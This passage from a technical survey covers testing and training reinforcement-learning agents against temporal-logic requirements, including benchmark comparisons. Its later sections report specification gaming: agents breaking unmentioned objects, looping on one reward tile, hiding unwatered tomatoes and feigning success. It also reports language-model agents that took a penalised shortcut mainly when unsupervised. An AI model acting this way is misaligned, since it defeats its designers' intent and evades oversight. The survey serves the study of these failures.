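Similar limits apply to training. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in an unknown environment. They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which requires the algorithm to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

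They prove that this is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps always settles the formula, that is, when the formula is both safe and co-safe. "Reach B within two steps" meets this condition, but F b, G ¬h and the full requirement of the running example do not.

The argument uses two possible worlds. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The worlds differ only in which action leads to the goal. An agent that always chooses that action reaches the goal with probability 1, but it can only guess which action is right until it has left the starting state at least once.

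The probability of leaving within N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. However large N is, p could be so small that the agent probably learns nothing. The number of samples must be at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 samples when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on such worlds, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

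The theorem is about finding a good policy, so it doesn't directly apply to checking a fixed one, where the tester doesn't have to work out which action is best. But rare transitions that no run has shown are a problem in both tasks, and the same extra knowledge helps with both. Perez and colleagues give a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee for all LTL formulas by letting the number of samples also depend on the recurrence time.

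A fixed policy also allows one-sided conclusions without this knowledge. A run that reaches B has satisfied F b whatever happens later, so the probability of reaching B within the step limit is a lower bound on the probability of ever reaching it. Similarly, the probability of staying out of H until the limit is an upper bound on the probability of staying out forever. Only the lower bound can be reassuring, because the true probability of staying out of H forever could still be 0 however high the upper bound is. For G F a, which requires infinitely many visits to A, finite runs alone give neither a lower nor an upper bound.

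### Starts and maps outside the sample

The bounds apply only to the conditions from which the tester sampled runs. For example, thousands of failure-free runs from the starting line of the ring track would not have revealed that the network could not drive on the top half.

If each run uses a new random map, the result applies to other maps generated the same way. Reusing maps reduces the effective sample size. Chakraborty and colleagues played 100 games on each of 1,000 random *Frozen Lake* maps, and their best trained network won 81% of games. All games on one map share the same holes and walls, so the sample size for predicting performance on new maps is 1,000, not 100,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, instead of 0.4.

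An average over maps can also hide how the failures are distributed. A policy with a 99% success rate might fail once in a hundred runs on every map, or fail every time on one map in a hundred. Someone who plans to use the agent on a single map needs to know which. Several runs on each map can distinguish these cases, but add little to the precision of the overall average.

### Searching for failures

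Random testing becomes inefficient as agents improve. To show at 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) discusses importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change.

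Suppose the short route's three dangerous moves each slip only once in 10,000 attempts, so the route fails in about 3 of every 10,000 runs. In 1,000 ordinary runs, a tester would probably see no failure at all. Now let these moves slip half the time in the simulation. Seven runs in eight fail, and each failure counts with a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated probability. A run that slips on its first dangerous move has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. One that slips on its second has weight 0.0004, and one that slips on its third has weight 0.0008. The average over all runs, counting successes as 0, is

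0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.25 × 0.0004 + 0.125 × 0.0008 = 0.0003,

which is the correct failure probability. This requires knowing the true slip probabilities. Scher and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of simulated probabilities can make the estimate less precise than ordinary sampling.

Other methods try to find a failure without estimating how likely it is. Some search for the combination of disturbances that gives the lowest STL score. Others train a second agent to choose disturbances that make the first one fail.

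*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests the agent in or near boundary states, where a wrong action makes an unsafe state unavoidable, and checks whether the agent gets away safely. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly combine and alter promising test runs, keeping those that come closest to failure. With the same amount of simulation, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing. Combining parts of two runs can produce a sequence that the agent would never follow, so the researchers reran the resulting episodes to confirm that the policy really failed.

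Reward is a poor guide to failures once an agent is good. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward, so a search based on reward can't identify the successes that were close to failure. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) instead start with situations they expect to be hard, based on the task. On *Frozen Lake*, these are maps with more holes.

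After that, the method fills the largest gaps between earlier tests. If a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes near 1, the value farthest from all of them, and the one after that goes near 0.5. Spreading the tests out matters because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Failures can cover large blocks of similar situations or occur at isolated points. The method cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

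A single failing run found this way proves that the policy can violate the requirement, provided that the simulator and labels are correct. It doesn't show how often the policy does so. Suppose a search controls the slips in the running example and stops each run after 10 moves. It can make the short route fail with one slip above H, and the long route fail with two slips on the top row. But under this limit, the short route fails at least 14% of the time and the long route only 2.3%.

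A search for failures that finds none gives no bound on the failure probability unless it has covered every possibility, because its tests are not a random sample of the runs the agent will face. A tester still needs random runs to get such a bound.

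## How often do trained agents meet such requirements?

Researchers also use random test runs to compare training methods. Guo and colleagues' benchmark, SpecRLBench, compares five methods that train agents to follow temporal-logic formulas, including formulas the agents never saw in training. Its grid world is LetterWorld, the source of the nested formulas above.

### LetterWorld

LetterWorld has 7 × 7 cells. Its 12 letters, a to l, fill 24 of them and move to new random cells at the start of every run. The agent sees the whole grid and can go up, down, left or right. If it walks off one edge, it comes back on the opposite side. A run lasts at most 75 steps.

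Moves are deterministic, so ordinary search can find a shortest solution from the map and the formula. Guo and colleagues run this search to measure how close the agents come to the fewest possible steps. When a run fails, the cause is therefore almost always the agent, not the grid.

The benchmark reports three rates and a step count:

- The success rate is the share of runs that satisfy the formula.
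- The violation rate is the share of runs that break it for good.
- The "other" rate is the share of runs that do neither before time runs out.
- The step count is the average length of the successful runs.

Training involves chance, so Guo and colleagues trained every method five times with different random seeds. They ran each resulting policy 100 times and averaged the results.

### How the methods give the formula to the agent

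All five methods train one small network to follow many formulas. They differ in what the network receives as input.

LTL2Action, from Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the agent the formula itself. It updates the formula by progression after each step and passes the result to a graph neural network as a tree of operators and letters. The agent has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean.

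**GCRL-LTL** trains the agent to reach single goals. For a new formula, it builds an automaton, searches the automaton for a promising sequence of goals, and sends the agent to those goals one at a time. It relies on a cutoff value to steer the agent away from forbidden cells, and the best cutoff can differ between formulas.

**RAD-embeddings** first trains a network to turn automata into lists of numbers, then trains the policy on those lists. Its automata can represent only tasks that an agent can complete in finite time.

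**DeepLTL** (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) turns each path through the automaton into a sequence of steps, each with labels to reach and labels to avoid. For the running example, the sequence is "reach A, avoiding B and H", then "reach B, avoiding H". The agent's network takes the whole sequence as input, so the agent can account for later goals. When there are several sequences, the agent follows the one that a second network rates as most promising.

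**GenZ-LTL**, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent only the current step of such a plan. It also simplifies what the agent sees. In LetterWorld, it replaces every letter with a mark for "reach", "avoid" or "neutral", so a new formula never produces an unfamiliar kind of input. Another network estimates whether the agent will enter a forbidden cell at any later time, and training treats avoidance as a constraint rather than as part of the reward. If the agent takes too long to reach a goal, it switches to an alternative.

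### Familiar and unseen formulas

In the next table, familiar formulas come from the same distribution as the training formulas, and unseen formulas come from a different one. Each entry gives the result for familiar formulas first, then the result for unseen ones.

| Method | Success | Violation | Other | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 6.5 → 18.1 |
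| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 12.2 → 25.2 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 13.6 → 30.8 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.27 | 7.3 → 14.3 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 6.8 → 13.1 |

The 2025 paper on GenZ-LTL used other formulas in LetterWorld and found the same ranking of methods. On its four harder formulas, success rates averaged 0.95 for GenZ-LTL, 0.82 for RAD-embeddings, 0.76 for DeepLTL, 0.65 for GCRL-LTL and 0.24 for LTL2Action.

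Guo and colleagues attribute the drop on unseen formulas to structures and sequence lengths absent from training. But longer formulas also give an agent more chances to fail, even if it handles each goal equally well. The five familiar formulas have two or three goals each, 2.6 on average, while the five unseen formulas have five goals each. If an agent reaches every goal with the same probability, a success rate of s on the familiar formulas should become about s^(5/2.6) on the unseen ones.

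| Method | Familiar | Expected from length alone | Measured on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

This rough calculation comes within 0.07 of the measured rate for four of the methods. Their agents may do about as well on each goal in new formulas as in familiar ones. LTL2Action is the exception, apparently because its network can't generalize to formula trees larger than those it trained on.

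### More goals, more choices, more forbidden letters

Guo and colleagues also varied the formulas more systematically. With one letter per goal and nothing to avoid, the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as the number of goals rose from 2 to 10.

Surprisingly, LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often when the formulas offered more choices, even though the added choices made the formulas easier to satisfy. For example, a run that visits a and then b satisfies both F(a ∧ F b) and F((a ∨ l) ∧ F(k ∨ b)), and many other runs satisfy only the second. Since the tasks themselves were easier, the agents were probably struggling with the more complicated formulas.

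Adding forbidden letters makes the task itself harder. Violation rates then rose substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL, whose success rate nevertheless fell.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) reports a similar decline on an 8 × 8 chessboard. The agent is a white king that must reach squares attacked by certain black pieces and avoid squares attacked by others. All the methods tested did worse as the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five.

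### Endless tasks

SpecRLBench also includes tasks that never end. One of the response tasks is

(G F a) ∧ G(a → (F(b ∧ F c) ∧ (¬d U e))) ∧ G ¬(f ∨ g ∨ h ∨ i).

The agent must keep returning to letter a forever, and after each visit it must go to b and then c. It must also reach e without touching d first, and never touch four other letters. The recurrence tasks require the agent to keep visiting five letters and never touch six others.

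These tasks have no success rate, so the table shows progress as the average number of visits to the automaton's accepting states in runs without a violation.

| Method | Response: violation rate | Response: progress count | Recurrence: violation rate | Recurrence: progress count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 0.47 | 6.2 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| DeepLTL | 0.21 | 26.0 | 0.37 | 13.0 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.01 | 60.5 | 0.03 | 49.5 |

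The violation rates in Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper are much lower, at 0.04 to 0.09 for DeepLTL and 0.18 to 0.30 for GCRL-LTL. The paper's endless tasks permanently forbid only two or three letters. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was tested.

Part of the gap between methods may come from how they balance speed against safety. Jackermeier and Abate chose an objective that favors faster policies, even if those satisfy the formula slightly less often. In the running example, suppose completing the task is worth 1 and each step multiplies that value by 0.94, the discount SpecRLBench uses for LetterWorld. The short route is then worth about 0.67 and the long route 0.59, so training would favor the short route, which enters H in 14% of runs. A penalty of 1 for entering H lowers the short route's value to 0.55 and reverses the preference. The favored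 route thus depends on the size of the penalty, which is a good reason to treat avoidance as a constraint, as GenZ-LTL does.

### Agents that get stuck

On finite tasks in LetterWorld, running out of time is often a more common failure than touching a forbidden letter. In the 2025 paper, DeepLTL's agents violated the four harder formulas in 1% of runs and ran out of time in 23%. The timeouts are odd because successful runs took 10.6 steps on average and the limit is 75.

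The likely explanation is that the agents walk in circles. Guo and colleagues removed randomness from the agents' choices during these tests. On a fixed map without slips, DeepLTL's next move then depends only on its cell and its progress in the task. The map has 49 cells, so an agent that makes no progress for 49 moves must have revisited a cell, and it then repeats the same moves forever. More time would not help, but an occasional random move might.

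Agents can also get stuck when part of a formula is impossible. Guo and colleagues tested this in a continuous environment with colored zones, using the formula

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta).

The blue and green zones were placed closer to the agent than magenta but did not overlap, so the agent could only succeed by going to magenta. The other methods' agents mostly got stuck trying to be in both blue and green at once. GenZ-LTL's agent gave up on them after its time limit and went to magenta.

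Even this formula was satisfiable as a whole, like all the others in that paper, so the reported rates don't show what an agent does when its instructions are impossible to carry out. It might stop safely or wander into a forbidden region.

### Where the ranking changes

GenZ-LTL does not always perform best. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), which extends the chessboard work, presents StructLTL. Like DeepLTL, StructLTL shows the agent the whole sequence of goals. It describes each goal with a short logical formula such as a ∧ ¬c, whereas DeepLTL lists every combination of labels that satisfies the goal.

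They tested it in a continuous environment where all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. The table gives the range of success rates:

| Tasks | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| five simpler tasks | 0.92–1.00 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.93–0.99 |
| three tasks that require planning ahead | 0.49–0.65 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.92–0.94 |

Suppose the task is to reach purple or blue, and then green. An agent that knows only its current goal may go to purple because it is closer, but reaching purple makes green disappear. An agent that also knows about green can learn to choose blue. In LetterWorld, reaching one letter never removes another, so ignoring later goals usually adds a few steps at most.

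GenZ-LTL's other advantage in LetterWorld is the three-mark view of the grid. Jackermeier and colleagues could not apply this view in a simulated warehouse, where an agent may be carrying a crate while standing in a certain region. Without this view, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6% of runs on one crate-moving task, compared with 95% for StructLTL.

Each team's method did best overall in the team's own tests. This could be because researchers tend to choose environments with the problems their method is meant to solve, rather than because the comparisons were unfair. A ranking from LetterWorld may therefore not hold in a grid where visiting one region closes off another.

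### What the rates hide

An agent that never moves enters no forbidden region, so a low violation rate is reassuring only alongside a high success rate. On unseen formulas, the violation rate was 0.23 for LTL2Action and 0.11 for RAD-embeddings. But only 24% of LTL2Action's runs ended in success or violation, and nearly all of those were violations. Of the RAD-embeddings runs that ended in success or violation, about one in eight were violations.

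Four of the eight LetterWorld formulas in the 2025 paper, including F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, can't be violated in finite time. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still satisfy that formula by going to a, then c, then d. Including such formulas in an average violation rate makes every method look safer. On another of the four, LTL2Action succeeded in only 18% of runs but had a violation rate of 0.00. The reported violation rate for GCRL-LTL on the same formula is 0.15, so the count for that method must include something other than violations of the formula, perhaps breaches of the current goal's avoid list.

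A ban can also be weaker than it looks. One of the familiar formulas in SpecRLBench is

¬(c ∨ d) U ((¬e U l) ∧ F g),

which seems to forbid c and d at first. But the part after the first U can already be true at the start of the run, because it only concerns what happens later. An agent that walks through c on its way to l and then g therefore counts as a success.

Step counts are misleading because they leave out failed runs. LTL2Action has the lowest step count on familiar formulas, 6.5 compared with 6.8 for GenZ-LTL, but it succeeded in only 59% of runs. It may have succeeded mainly on maps where the letters were close together. A fairer comparison would use only maps that both agents solved.

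Rates of 0.00 need some caution too, because even 500 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The 500 runs in these tests also come from five different policies.

Policies trained by the same method with different seeds can perform very differently. On one set of endless chessboard tasks, Giuri and colleagues report that DeepLTL has an average success rate of 40.0% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 49.0. That is the largest standard deviation possible for this average, so two policies must have always succeeded and three always failed. Their own method averages 86.0% with a standard deviation of 28.0, which is possible only if four policies succeeded every time and one succeeded about 30% of the time. None of these ten policies has a success rate close to its method's average, so anyone who wants to use one has to test that particular policy.

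## Why can an agent satisfy the formula and still behave in an unintended way?

The success rates in LetterWorld and the exact probabilities before them measure how often runs satisfy a formula. A policy can score 1 and still do something that the people who wrote the formula didn't want, which researchers call specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many of them involving specification gaming. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success.

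Most of the known cases involve reward functions. Formulas have the same weakness, and an agent doesn't need to be clever to expose it.

### The set of accepted traces

The argument has four steps.

1. The labelling function turns each trajectory into a trace, and the verdict depends only on the trace.
2. The formula accepts some traces and rejects the rest. It doesn't rank the traces it accepts.
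3. Training on the verdict alone therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer one accepted trajectory to another.
4. If some accepted trajectories go against the intent, the agent may settle on one of those.

Which policy the agent learns in training depends on factors the formula doesn't specify, such as the network's starting weights, the order of the agent's experiences and any extra rewards.

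The satisfaction probability ranks policies only by how often their traces satisfy the formula. In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) write Π_max for the set of policies with the highest satisfaction probability, and they need a separate cost function to choose among them. In the running example, Π_max is infinite and includes both the long route and a policy that walks back and forth between (1,2) and (1,3) a thousand times before setting out.

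The same problem also occurs in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller directly from a formula, without learning. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) call a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it does what the user intended. No tool can check this, because the intent isn't written down. They point out that if a formula requires too much, the synthesis tool fails and may return a counterexample, but if it requires too little, the tool returns a controller without warning. Similarly, a trained agent has a low probability of satisfying an impossible requirement but can get a perfect score on an incomplete one.

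### A vase on the safe route

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because an objective about one part of the environment gives the robot no reason to avoid disturbing the rest.

The running example could have a vase at (4,3) that breaks when the agent enters that cell. No proposition refers to the vase, so the cell would keep its empty label, and the requirement would still be G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b.

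Every policy that satisfies this requirement with probability 1 breaks the vase. To see why, consider how the agent gets into column 5, where B is. It has to move east from column 4, which has three cells:

- (4,1) is forbidden.
- From (4,2), a move east has a 0.05 chance of landing the agent in H. A policy that ever makes this move scores below 1.
- (4,3) is the only cell left, and the vase is there.

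The long route therefore scores higher than the short one, 1 compared with 0.857, even though it breaks the vase in every run that reaches B and the short route never touches it. The calculation is correct, but an agent that switches from the short route to the long one moves further from what people wanted as its score rises.

The cost function of Voloshin and colleagues would not stop the agent from breaking the vase either. It only ranks the policies in Π_max, all of which break the vase, so the agent would still break it however high the cost.

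In the vase grid of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent is meant to take a longer path around it. A preference for speed leads the agent to break the vase in that grid, whereas here the cause is a preference for safety.

### Adding a clause

The obvious reply is to mention the vase. Let v be true when the agent is in (4,3), and add G¬v to the requirement.

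The best achievable probability then falls to 0.95² = 0.9025. After visiting A, the agent has to get from column 3 to column 5, and (4,2) is now the only open cell in column 4. The agent can enter that cell only by going east from A, and can then reach column 5 only by going east again. Each of these moves has a 0.05 chance of ending in H, so no policy can do better than 0.95 × 0.95. An agent achieves this bound by following the top row to (3,3), where slips are harmless, then going south into A and east along the middle row.

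Four routes compare as follows, if a run ends at B or on entering H:

| Route | Original requirement | Vase survives | Requirement with G¬v |
|---|---|---|---|
| top row to A, top row to B (the long route) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| middle row to A, top row to B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| top row to A, middle row to B | 0.9025 | 1 | 0.9025 |
| middle row to A, middle row to B (the short route) | 0.857 | 1 | 0.857 |

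With the added clause, the top-scoring policy no longer breaks the vase, as intended. But it enters H in almost 10% of runs, whereas the long route never did. People may accept this if H is a wet floor, but if H is a stairwell, they would probably prefer a broken vase. The amended formula can't express either preference, because it treats a run that breaks the vase and a run that enters H equally as violations.

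A reward function can express it. Suppose that completing the task is worth 1, entering H costs h and breaking the vase costs c. The long route is then worth 1 − c, and the route that spares the vase is worth 0.9025 − 0.0975h. Sparing the vase is better only if

c > 0.0975(1 + h).

If the penalty for entering H is 20, the vase has to be worth more than about 2. Someone still has to choose these numbers. People who prefer formulas can compute the two probabilities separately, as in the table, and decide for themselves.

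Some repairs neither lower the score nor add moves. If the vase is moved to (1,3), the first cell of the long route, the agent can avoid it by going east to (2,2) and then north to (2,3). This route also scores 1 and takes the same number of moves on average. Under the original formula, whether the vase survives depends on how training happens to break the tie between the two routes. With the clause, the agent avoids the vase.

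In both cases, though, someone first has to anticipate the vase. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) call listing every such constraint "labor-intensive and brittle". *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. It argues that designers can't feasibly anticipate all such effects, and that some are unavoidable.

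### Clauses that go wrong

Even when people have noticed a gap in a formula, the clause that closes it can be hard to write. A standard example in synthesis is an arbiter, a controller that shares one resource among several clients. The formula requires it to grant every request eventually and never to grant two clients access at once. An arbiter can satisfy this formula by giving each client a turn in rotation, whether or not anyone has asked.

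To stop unrequested grants, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing G(r → F g) with G(r ↔ F g), where r is a request and g is a grant. The new formula is too strong, because no arbiter can satisfy it when a client makes no request at the first step and makes one at the second. Since r is false at the first step, F g must be false there too, which rules out any grant for the rest of the run, but the request at the second step requires one.

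Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, have a version that works:

G(g → X(¬g W r)) ∧ (¬g W r).

The added clauses forbid a grant before the first request, and a further grant until there is a new request. The paper argues that such clauses are easy to forget, hard to get right and often more restrictive than intended. To require "as few unnecessary grants as possible", it instead keeps the simple formula and adds a score that ranks the controllers satisfying it.

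The choice of score also matters when several controllers satisfy the formula. For example, three controllers can all meet a requirement to answer each request within two steps. One grants constantly, one grants immediately on request, and one waits whenever it can. If every grant lowers the score, the third controller wins because one late grant can answer two requests. If only unnecessary grants lower the score, the second and third tie.

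Some intentions can't be written as an LTL clause. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls force both robots to change rows through the middle column. The first robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the second must keep visiting the other two. Since the second robot could block the middle forever, the formula requires the first to keep visiting its corners only if the second keeps visiting its own.

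The synthesis tool slugs found a simple solution in which, once the second robot has gone to the upper row, the first moves into the lower left corner and stays there. The second robot can then never visit that corner again, so the condition is false and the formula is true.

The designers wanted the second robot always to be able to reach its corners. A clause requiring it to reach them would be too strong, because the first robot can't force it to move. A single trace can't show whether the second robot can still reach its corners, because it records only what happened. Majumdar and colleagues show that no change to the formula can express this requirement, so they build it into the synthesis algorithm. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) lists cooperation with the environment as a separate goal from correctness, and notes that traditional LTL synthesis achieves only correctness.

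### Kinds of gap

An unlabelled effect like the broken vase is one reason a formula can fail to capture the intent, and the running example allows several others.

The formula leaves the route and timing open. F b requires the agent to reach b eventually but sets no deadline, so a policy that first walks back and forth a thousand times still satisfies it with probability 1. If other robots need the cell (1,3), this policy gets in their way. A deadline would rule it out, but a tight one favors the short route. Bloem and colleagues also object that the right fixed deadline depends on details such as how much happens in one step.

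An agent may also undo its work after completing the task. Suppose it should carry a parcel from A to B. It does so by the long route, then picks the parcel up again and takes it back to A. The trace is

∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ {a} ∅ ∅ ∅ {b} ∅ ∅ ∅ {a},

which satisfies the requirement. Replacing F b with F G b would make the agent stay in B eventually, although a proposition about the parcel would be closer to the point. The nested version of the requirement leaves even more freedom, because its ban on H lapses at B.

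Sometimes an agent visits A before B, as the formula requires, but doesn't do what it was meant to do in A. The earlier agent, for example, reached B without the item it should have picked up in A. An agent can even visit A by accident. The policy that always goes east at (3,3) satisfies the formula only when a slip moves the agent into A. Adding a proposition that becomes true when the agent picks up the item lets the formula require the pickup itself.

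Finally, a probability threshold can allow a known failure. The short route satisfies a requirement of P≥0.85, and training that rewards speed can favor it over the long one. Each run that enters H violates the formula, but the requirement on the policy allows up to 15% of runs to do so, regardless of how bad those violations are or how easily the agent could have avoided them.

These cases differ from ordinary violations and from the labelling errors described earlier, and each calls for a different remedy:

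| Example | Formula on the correct trace | Recorded trace | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent slips into H, and the monitor reports it | violated | correct | the policy, if a better one exists |
| the agent slips into H, but the map doesn't mark the cell | violated | wrong | the labelling function |
| the agent breaks a vase that no proposition mentions | satisfied | correct | the requirement |

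If the formula contains G¬v but the map marks the wrong cell, the fault is again in the labelling function. Telling a gap from a labelling error requires knowing which facts the propositions were supposed to cover.

### Grids with a hidden score

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small grid worlds in 2017 to demonstrate such problems. In each grid, the agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures what the designers wanted. In most of the grids, the agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step.

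Their closest counterpart to the vase is a grid with a box in the way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. The hidden score subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if against a wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the grid and reports that the direct route scores 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden score, while the longer route scores 43 on both. Both routes satisfy the formula "eventually reach the goal".

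The designers wanted the agent to keep the option of moving the box back, which again concerns what could happen. Here, though, a clause can cover it, because one can use the map to identify and label the irreversible box positions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* notes that after pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back but is then on the other side of it. A clause requiring a way back to the exact starting state would therefore be wrong, because it would reject both routes.

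Three of the other grids show different gaps:

- In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and it can earn just as much by stepping on and off a single tile.
- In the tomato garden, the agent receives reward for tomatoes that look watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, they all do.
- In the absent-supervisor grid, a shortcut carries a penalty of 30, which the agent receives only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score always subtracts it.

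Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two recent algorithms at the time, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In all four grids, both algorithms learned to earn a high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score.

Leike and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no information about the hidden score, because designers of real systems will also leave things out. That is their reply to anyone who might call the test unfair. They add that an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. An agent that performs badly when its environment changes, however, loses reward, so training pushes it to improve. Similarly, more training can reduce violations of a formula, but it cannot add a requirement that the formula leaves out.

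### The same grids with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt included the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal, the rewards or anything about safety. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each grid.

These are the averages for the grid with the box:

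| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

The penalty is at most 10 per run, so an average difference of 6.4 means that GPT-5-mini left the box in a bad position in at least 64% of runs. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the figure is at least 95%. Çağatan and Zhao, however, don't consider these differences large.

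In this part of the study, the models did what a capable agent does by default with an object that nobody has mentioned, which usually meant pushing it permanently out of the way. "Reward hacking" seems the wrong name for this, because the models didn't know what the rewards were.

An agent can also score well by accident. In a grid with a tile that may switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden score, which penalizes agents that disable the switch. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. These runs would also have satisfied a formula.

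Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models got a visible reward of about 22 in the boat race but a hidden score near 0, because they stepped back and forth on one tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without this training, sailed proper laps and got a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The visible reward is almost the same for both behaviors because in each case every second move earns 3 and every move loses 1, so a perfect run of 50 moves earns 25.

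In the absent-supervisor grid, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. An agent that always took the shortcut would be penalized in half its runs and could average a visible reward of at most 35, so the model must have learned to avoid the shortcut in most supervised runs. The 15-point gap between its two scores suggests that it took the shortcut in nearly all unsupervised runs.

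Finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer memory and extra randomness in training all failed to remove these problems. Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation, though Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models fail to explore and settle on a rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. Even perfect exploration would lead to the same behavior, because laps in the boat race would earn the agent no more than its current strategy, and the shortcut earns more when there is no supervisor.

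It does fit another of their grids, an island surrounded by water. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which ends the run and so loses less reward than wandering for 50 steps. Most of the models never learned to reach the goal, which would have earned far more reward, but one of the 14-billion-parameter runs did.

### What formulas do better

A reward function that leaves out the same facts as the formula has the same gap. Under the simple reward from earlier (+1 for A, +1 for B and −1 for H), the long route earns 2, and the short route averages about 1.66 if a run ends on entering H. Like the formula, this reward therefore favors the long route, which breaks the vase.

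Formulas do avoid some of the failures in these grids. Number the arrow tiles of the boat race clockwise from t₁ to t₄, with the boat starting just before t₁. The ordered-visit pattern then gives

(¬t₂ U t₁) ∧ (¬t₃ U t₂) ∧ (¬t₄ U t₃) ∧ F t₄.

An agent that steps back and forth on one tile never satisfies a requirement to visit goals in order. On the island, G ¬water ("never enter the water") makes an early death a violation rather than a way to save steps. In the absent-supervisor grid, a tester can check "never enter the shortcut" in every run, whether or not the supervisor was there.

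Sun and Shoukry adopt temporal logic partly because reward functions lead to specification gaming, and Manganaris and colleagues expect it to make agents conform more strictly to the intended behavior. These examples support both views where the intent concerns order, avoidance or completion, but the advantage disappears when no proposition represents a relevant fact.

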